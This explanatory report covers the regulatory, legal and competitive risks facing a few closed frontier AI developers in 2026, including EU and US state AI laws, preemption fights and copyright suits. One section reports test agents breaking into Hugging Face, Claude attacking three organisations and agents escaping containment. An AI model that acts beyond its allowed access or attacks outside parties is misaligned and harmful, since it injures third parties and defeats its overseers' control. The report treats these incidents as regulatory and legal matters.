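# Security, legal and competitive risks facing a small number of closed frontier AI developers

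## Who the closed frontier developers are and why being few exposes them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most such companies keep their best models closed, meaning that the models stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud partner, and customers pay to send them requests over the internet. In late 2026, five American companies sell closed models at or close to the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A judge, ministry or rival that wants to reach the most capable AI therefore has very few companies to approach.

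These companies withhold their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The file containing them can run to several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download that file. The standard definition of open source also asks for information about training data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with it. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to judge them harshly.

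### The developers in late 2026

Three companies released new top models within nine days in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Fable 5.2 scored 65, Astra 62 and Carbon 60 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

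Meta is the newcomer, having begun selling its closed model, Muse Wonder, through its own service on 12 October (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranked it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He wrote in October, before Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released their November models.

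xAI has the weakest claim to a place on the list. It has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, and Musk himself conceded on 10 November that its next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Opus 5.5. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but offered no test results to support this, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) points out.

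The main open-weight developers are Chinese. In *Open models recap*, a July podcast with the engineer Florian Brand, Lambert discussed seven or eight of them, including Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Zhipu AI (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, MiniMax, Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. Western companies had fallen far behind in open-weight models. By Lambert's count in October, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one without two releases that month, from Meta and the American start-up Reflection. The French company Mistral had also announced a strong model by then, but had not made its weights available to download.

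Some companies release both closed and open models. Three days after Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark, the preceding model line. Alibaba built its following on downloadable models, but the release table in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists its November model, Qwen4-Max, as available only as a paid service. Still, Mozilla found that the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open.

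### What a developer keeps by staying closed

Customers use a closed model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. They must first accept the developer's terms of service, a contract that sets out what they may do with the model and its answers. Many buy access through a cloud company instead of from the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Fable 5.2, but who runs the machines varies. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* lists one Google Cloud version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, while Anthropic hosts the version on Microsoft's platform.

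When cloud companies resell a closed model, customers have more places to buy it but still depend on one developer. Buying the same model from two clouds protects a customer if one cloud fails, but not if the developer withdraws the model. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same price from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a small unit of text, often part of a word). Resellers can also limit access. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Microsoft first offered it through a limited-access programme (Sweetman and Moneypenny, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

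Staying closed gives the developer four powers, and each of them gives somebody else a way in.

The most obvious benefit of keeping a model closed is that its developer can charge for it. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. It could not keep charging that much if customers could download the model and run it themselves. But competitors can also buy the model's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Developers forbid this in their terms, but the terms don't physically prevent it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals who buy chat logs from other people's legitimate accounts, and grey-market relays called transfer stations that bypass the developers' geographic restrictions.

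A closed developer can also monitor how its models are used, because every request passes through its systems or a partner's. It can look for patterns of abuse and shut down the accounts responsible. Anthropic reported in September that it had banned accounts and blocked the internet addresses of particular organisations this way. The records that make this monitoring possible can also be used as evidence. In a US civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents and a judge can enforce the demand, so a company that stores its customers' conversations may have to give some of them to a plaintiff. The developer of an open-weight model often has no comparable records, because the conversations are held by whoever runs each copy. A plaintiff would have to pursue those operators one at a time.

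A closed developer can also change the model or decide which customers get which version. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable carries strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. More ordinary changes also affect customers. TecAdmin warns programmers that they cannot turn off Fable 5.2's reasoning and that the model returns an error for one setting that code written for older Claude models may still use. Because the developer can adjust the safeguards, a government that finds them too loose, or too strict for its own purposes, can pressure the company to do so.

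Finally, a closed developer can withdraw a model from everyone who uses it. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026 as a routine matter, AI Central noted that every application built on them "had to migrate or break". That summer the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of national security concerns about what the models could do in cyberattacks. It then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, describes the Anthropic models more bluntly as "pulled due to government directives". Such a directive works because there is one company to send it to and that company can comply within hours. Moonshot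 could likewise close its own Kimi service, but it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

Meta's release of Muse Spark Open suggests that a developer has less control over how a model is used once it releases the weights. The licence requires companies that put the model in a product to display the words "Built with Muse", and those with more than $20 million a month in revenue need a separate agreement. Everyone must accept an acceptable use policy, and the conditions extend to the model's outputs. These terms are close to those of a closed service, but Lambert expects many users to ignore them and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He notes that almost nobody complied when Meta asked for a similar label on its earlier Llama models. A closed developer can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, whereas Meta would have to find the user and sue.

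Open-weight developers avoid this exposure but give up income, and they also reduce what the closed companies can earn. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, an analyst's newsletter, argues that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because a buyer with a good enough free alternative will not pay much more for a closed one. If he is right, each strong open model reduces the value of the first of the four powers, while the legal and political exposure that comes with the other three remains unchanged.

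### A measure of concentration

When there are only a few closed developers, a single incident can affect a larger share of the market. The features described so far don't depend on the number of companies. In a market of fifty closed developers, each would still have its own logs and off switch.

Suppose that each shock (a lawsuit, an order, a theft) strikes one company, and that the probability of a company being the target equals its market share, s. A company with half the market is then the target half the time, and when it is, half the market suffers. It contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the expected damage. Two others with 30 and 20 percent contribute 0.09 and 0.04. The sum of s squared is 0.38, so the average shock reaches 38 percent of the market. With ten companies of equal size the same sum is ten times 0.01, or 0.10. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use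 it to judge how concentrated an industry is. (The shares here are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for AI.)

The result depends on how the attacker chooses a target. If the attacker picks one of the three companies at random, the expected share falls to 0.33, and if the attacker always picks the largest, it rises to 0.50. Those differences are modest. Concentration has a larger effect when several companies can be in trouble at once. If every company, large or small, has an independent 10 percent chance of trouble in a given year, the expected share of the market in trouble is 10 percent with either three companies or ten. But the chance that at least half the market is in trouble at once is about 11 percent with the three unequal companies and about 0.2 percent with the ten equal ones. That chance probably matters more than the average to a hospital or an army that cannot do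 without the service.

The index leaves out shocks that hit every company together. A law that binds all frontier developers covers the whole market whether there are three of them or ten. Shared suppliers have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Amazon and Microsoft each resell both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so a failure at either supplier would affect both developers. Shocks can also spread by precedent. Hiscott and colleagues observe that the government's request to OpenAI mirrored its earlier directive to Anthropic, which suggests that the two shocks were not independent.

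The index also does not account for how quickly customers can move to another model, and it does not specify which quantity to use for market share. By June 2026, the five models with the highest token counts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, were all open-weight. They did not lead in the number of requests, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Anyone who computes the index for AI has to choose between tokens, requests and revenue, and that choice could easily affect the result more than the formula does.

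### The case that size protects

A few big companies are arguably safer than many small ones, because a good legal department and a serious security programme cost much the same whether a company is large or medium-sized. If the two together cost $200 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 1 percent of it on them, while a company with $2 billion spends 10 percent and will be tempted to economise.

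The argument is stronger still for theft of weights, because one leak is enough to put a model of that class into other hands. If each company has a 5 percent chance per year of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent with three companies and about 40 percent with ten. The second figure would be higher if it accounted for the smaller companies, which probably have weaker security. These percentages are also invented, but the risk would rise with the number of companies whatever the exact figures, as long as the companies hold models of similar value.

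Being few also helps the developers cooperate. Tom's Hardware reports that the major Western developers pledged earlier in 2026 to work together against distillation, and five companies can share warnings about a suspicious customer far more easily than fifty could. But coordination among so few companies can also attract suspicion under competition law. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Critics called the informal agreement a cartel, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

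A government that relies on one of three capable suppliers should be reluctant to harm it, but in 2026 the US government held back releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which Lambert puts in the top tier of frontier developers. Their importance seems to have been the reason for the intervention. It may also have helped keep the interruptions short, since both companies are selling newer models again, but that is much weaker protection than a government choosing not to intervene. xAI may have more protection from governments than its models alone would give it, because it shares an owner with the Starlink satellite network. Size seems most useful against threats that money can address, such as litigation and burglary. It does little against a government worried about what a model can do, and nothing to deter a rival looking for a good model to copy.

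Four pressures follow from this position. Regulators write rules that apply only to the few companies at the top. Plaintiffs sue them over training data, harm to users and market conduct. Governments use contracts, licences, orders and threats, rather than rules that bind all developers, to change what a particular developer does. Rivals copy them by training on their models' answers or by stealing weights and trade secrets.

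## Regulation that falls on a handful of firms

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois regulate the most capable AI models without naming the companies that develop them. Their laws instead apply based on how much computing goes into training a model. The three states also reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. These tests are aimed at the big closed developers, but they can also apply to an open-weight developer that trains on the same scale.

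### How the thresholds select companies

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The Act classes such a model as posing systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. According to the European Commission, these include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

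The compute threshold is only a presumption, so the European Commission can designate models below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also change the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the rules target the most advanced models at a given time, which "a handful of companies" develop.

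American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, the figure that IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives for New York's law. New York's legislators originally wanted a second test that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, but they dropped it when they replaced much of their text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

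A model can fall between the European and American thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 300 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would have the EU's extra duties but none under the three state laws.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, came first. It addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer. The main burden falls on "large frontier developers", which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes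 as those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. They must publish a written safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds a registration duty, set out in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law). A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its "required share". The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

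Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make these developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits, which again apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, begin only in 2028.

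Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, call the resulting state laws a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, instead calls them a "de facto national compliance standard", because a developer that sells across the country will have to meet them anyway. The second description seems more accurate for frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's wording for the risk of mass casualties, and a company that has prepared for one state will have done much of the work for the others, though it will still have to deal with separate offices and deadlines.

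The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, which resells software to governments, puts the Illinois maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and about 0.015 percent for one that takes in $20 billion.

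### From a question to a fine in the EU

The EU's powers are much stronger. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises model developers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

If the AI Office suspects that a developer has poorly assessed the systemic risks of a new model, it can begin with an informal dialogue or go straight to a formal request for documents and information. Under Article 91, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer remains responsible for the answers even if its outside lawyers supplied them.

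If a developer's answers are inadequate, Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the developer's answers were adequate. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the Commission's procedural rules of 20 July, lets the Commission ask for access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, and for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to disable logs that would record what the evaluators do. A closed developer protects its weights partly by limiting who can reach them and watching those who do, so these powers may worry it more than a fine. The experts must promise confidentiality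 and maintain security protocols, but each additional person with access adds to the risk of a leak.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid some of these requests by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Recall would work far better on a closed model than on an open-weight one that people have already downloaded.

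The last step is a fine, which *Article 101* allows if the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, mishandled a request for information, refused access for an evaluation or ignored a requested measure. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

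The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an assumed turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The two limits are equal at €500 million of turnover. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A start-up with €100 million in turnover could in theory pay 15 percent of it, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

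Basing the cap on the preceding year's turnover also favours fast-growing companies. If our developer turned over €10 billion last year and €30 billion this year, its maximum fine is €300 million, or 1 percent of this year's turnover.

Losing the European market would probably cost the developer more than a fine. If it earned a fifth of its €30 billion in annual sales in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it €6 billion, against a maximum fine of €900 million. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the July rules allow the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

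### How the 2026 incidents became legal problems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. (An agent is a model set up to carry out computer tasks by itself.) More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had accessed the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports further incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, and lists European, Australian and American sites among those agents attacked.

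An incident like this creates legal exposure even before anyone has decided whether the developer broke the law. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. But the regulator can use the report to decide what to ask, and the developer can be fined for a misleading answer even if the Commission never proves that the original test was unlawful.

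Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents. But she told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Her remarks give one side of a developing dispute, but if she is right about the companies' knowledge of their agents, prompt reporting is harder than the law assumes.

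The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the EU authorities, describes this in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as the end of a very cooperative period. According to Virkkunen, the AI Office first asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe.

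The Act may not cover the incidents, because the agents were being tested and some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Punto Informatico reports that, according to a Commission official, the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

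This interpretation would make a developer's duties depend on whether its containment fails. That has some logic, since people outside the company are at risk only after the agents get out. But it is unclear whether an agent that breaks into a company in the market has entered the market. People familiar with the case suggested a different argument to Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They said the Act exempts research activities, but the incidents might still show that the developers failed to assess risks during their internal research. The Commission could make that case without claiming that an escaped agent is a product, but it would still have to persuade a court that the duty to assess risk begins before a model goes on sale.

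*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This fits the second argument better than the official's statement about testing. A court may have to resolve the difference.

The Commission has not confirmed any formal proceedings, though several outlets have described its questions as an investigation. In December, anonymous sources told Bloomberg they expected it to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By early December, the EU had not publicly confirmed any enforcement against the two companies beyond this first step, and neither had paid a fine.

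American authorities are also investigating. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September about the break-in. Virkkunen says that several US states are investigating too.

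Congressional scrutiny is likely to continue under the Democratic majorities elected to both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that incoming committee chairs had promised oversight of AI companies, chips and data centres. Congressional committees can demand documents and make executives testify in public. They cannot fine a developer, but regulators or plaintiffs may use the evidence they uncover.

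### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

The US has no federal law equivalent to the EU's AI Act. Much of the argument in Washington has been about preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president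 nor the FTC can cancel state laws on their own.

The administration has had more success with persuasion. In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. It would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. The White House wrote to a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

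US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have been working on a national AI law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their draft in June. That month, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a House draft. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. One clause would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

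In November, Trahan published an outline that reverses much of this. It proposes "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would let Illinois keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, although somebody would have to decide which were stricter. For now, no federal statute overrides the three state laws, and developers have to prepare for those in New York and Illinois to take effect in January. The elections also gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, so further state laws seem likely.

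The White House has meanwhile taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on what the signatories called "super intelligence" with the heads of all five closed developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and Nvidia, which makes the chips most of them use, the Associated Press reported. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, whereas Illinois can penalise a company that skips its audit. Breaking the accord may still have legal consequences, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deceiving customers.

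### Whether regulation protects the companies it targets

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by making compliance so expensive that newcomers can't compete. The developers and their allies tend to complain instead that the rules single out a few successful companies. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

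The capture argument depends on the fixed costs of compliance, which, like those of lawyers and security, weigh less on larger companies. If a safety framework, an audit and the staff to handle both cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that is 1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.025 percent for one with $20 billion. The law would therefore burden a challenger that has just crossed the threshold much more than it would burden Google.

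The state laws, however, barely regulate challengers below the threshold. A start-up with $50 million in revenue does not need the audit, which gives it a small advantage over the leaders. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argued at a debate in December that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on small businesses. But the examples in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) are age checks and conflicting definitions of AI products. These are real problems for small companies, but they don't come from the frontier laws, which exempt most small companies by design.

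The evidence on total costs is weak. The CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects because companies would adopt AI faster, which leaves only about $39 billion for everything else. The estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 passed in 2025 by the CCIA's count, so it is of very little use for estimating what SB 53 costs Anthropic or OpenAI.

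The EU's rules give the capture argument more support. Their compute test has no revenue exemption, so a small European company that trained a very large model would face the same systemic-risk duties as OpenAI, and its maximum fine could be a larger share of its turnover. Few small companies can afford that much training, but more could cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises it.

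Simple regulatory capture doesn't explain the companies' behaviour either. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists three sponsors, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups rather than developers. Anthropic did publicly endorse the bill. It already published its own safety policy, so the law would require little change from it and would make competitors do something similar. That is a commercial reason to support the law, though a company that sincerely wanted safer AI would also have endorsed it.

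Others have fought state AI laws. xAI sued Colorado over a broader AI law, as did the Justice Department, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. The CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters. A national standard would spare OpenAI from dealing with many different state laws and could also shield it from stricter ones, depending on how Congress handled preemption.

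The large developers probably did not design these laws to keep out competitors, since a lower revenue threshold would have served that purpose better and they are spending so much effort on replacing the laws. The laws single out a few companies because those companies train the models that worry lawmakers, and the known state penalties are tiny compared with their revenues. Regulatory capture is a more serious possibility in the federal bill. A weak national law that also barred the states from going further would give the incumbents lighter duties and protect them from new ones. Trahan's floor would remove most of that protection, and the nine organisations her office quoted praising the original bill did not include the CCIA.

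## Lawsuits over training data, harm to users and market conduct

Private lawsuits have cost the closed developers far more than regulators have. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. By comparison, Illinois can fine a developer $3 million for a repeat violation of its frontier AI law. Most of the other suits also concern copyright, but families have sued over deaths and injuries, and Elon Musk and his companies have sued OpenAI over its business conduct.

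### Copyright and fair use

To win a copyright case in the US, a plaintiff must own the work and show that the defendant copied it without permission. Developers rarely deny copying, because training a model on a text requires copying it. They rely instead on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. The AI cases depend mostly on purpose and market effect. Developers argue that training turns books into something new, while copyright owners argue that the result competes with what they sell.

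In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. But Anthropic had also saved more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. Alsup found that this violated the authors' rights, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Under his ruling, Anthropic could owe damages for keeping a pirated copy of a book even if it had legally trained on a copy it bought.

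In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, even though Meta had also used pirate libraries. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal because a model can flood the market with cheap substitutes for the books it was trained on, a theory lawyers call market dilution. The authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of it. Alsup had dismissed the same worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would create too many competing books. Chhabria's ruling covered only those thirteen authors, and he left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them. Neither judge's ruling binds other courts.

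In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI had argued that its models don't store particular training texts and that users are responsible for what they make ChatGPT produce. The court rejected both arguments. It held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining does not cover that copy. OpenAI could appeal.

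The Munich and *Bartz* rulings conflict less than they appear to. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, whereas GEMA's case relied on lyrics that ChatGPT produced. If the German reasoning stands, it could be worse for open-weight developers than for closed ones, because anyone who publishes a model that contains illegal copies would be distributing those copies with every download.

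Developers have also won on procedural grounds. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by anonymous programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from the website GitHub. Weld (2026), in *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, reports that the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to argue about the material going into AI systems. The judges therefore didn't decide whether training on the code was legal.

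### Why Anthropic settled

US copyright law lets owners of registered works claim statutory damages without proving financial loss. The court sets an amount for each work, usually between $750 and $30,000, but up to $150,000 if the defendant infringed wilfully. Potential damages therefore rise with the number of works. Anthropic's settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026).

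| Amount per work | Total for 482,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilful infringement | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

The Indian Express puts the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That is too high for 482,000 works, even at the maximum award per work. It would fit a count closer to the 7 million files that Anthropic downloaded, but many of those were duplicates or books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time.

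Alsup certified the case as a class action in July 2025, which allowed three authors to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Without certification, the risk to Anthropic would have been small. If the three had owned ten eligible books between them, they could have won at most $1.5 million in statutory damages. Certification multiplied the number of works by tens of thousands without changing the evidence about Anthropic's conduct.

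A defendant in that position may settle even if it expects a low award. If a jury could award only $750 or $150,000 per work, the expected award would pass $1.5 billion once the chance of the higher figure exceeded about 1.6 percent. Juries can also choose amounts in between, which makes the settlement look even cheaper. A company that loses usually has to post a bond to delay payment while it appeals, so a verdict in the tens of billions could ruin it before a higher court heard the appeal.

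Developers can reasonably call the pressure created by class certification coercive, and Anthropic complained about it to the appeals court. But authors can reply just as reasonably that hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $3,000, so without class actions a company could pirate books from half a million owners and pay almost none of them.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected complaints that it was too small, calling them "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of what a trial might bring. She also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to just over $101 million, about 7 percent of the fund. By then, owners had filed claims for about 91 percent of the books.

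Alsup's ruling on training is one trial judge's decision, and the settlement means that no appeals court will review it in this case. Anthropic's deputy general counsel overstated its weight by saying that it "remains the law today". Some authors and publishers opted out of the settlement and are still suing Anthropic separately. In January 2026, a group of music publishers brought another case over about 20,000 songs, asking for roughly $3 billion, the maximum of $150,000 per song.

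### The New York Times and the question of market harm

The largest undecided copyright case is the one the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, which other news organisations have since joined. Both sides want the judge to rule on fair use without a trial. In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for that decision and claiming infringement of 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

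Statutory damages for 10.8 million works would total between $8.1 billion, at the minimum of $750 per work, and $1.6 trillion, at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. The upper figure is not a serious forecast, because the publishers would have to show that each work qualifies, and the law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. If the court counted each newspaper issue as one work, and each issue contained an assumed 200 articles, the number of works would fall to 54,000 and the range to between about $40 million and $8.1 billion. The publishers could answer that readers now get articles one at a time online.

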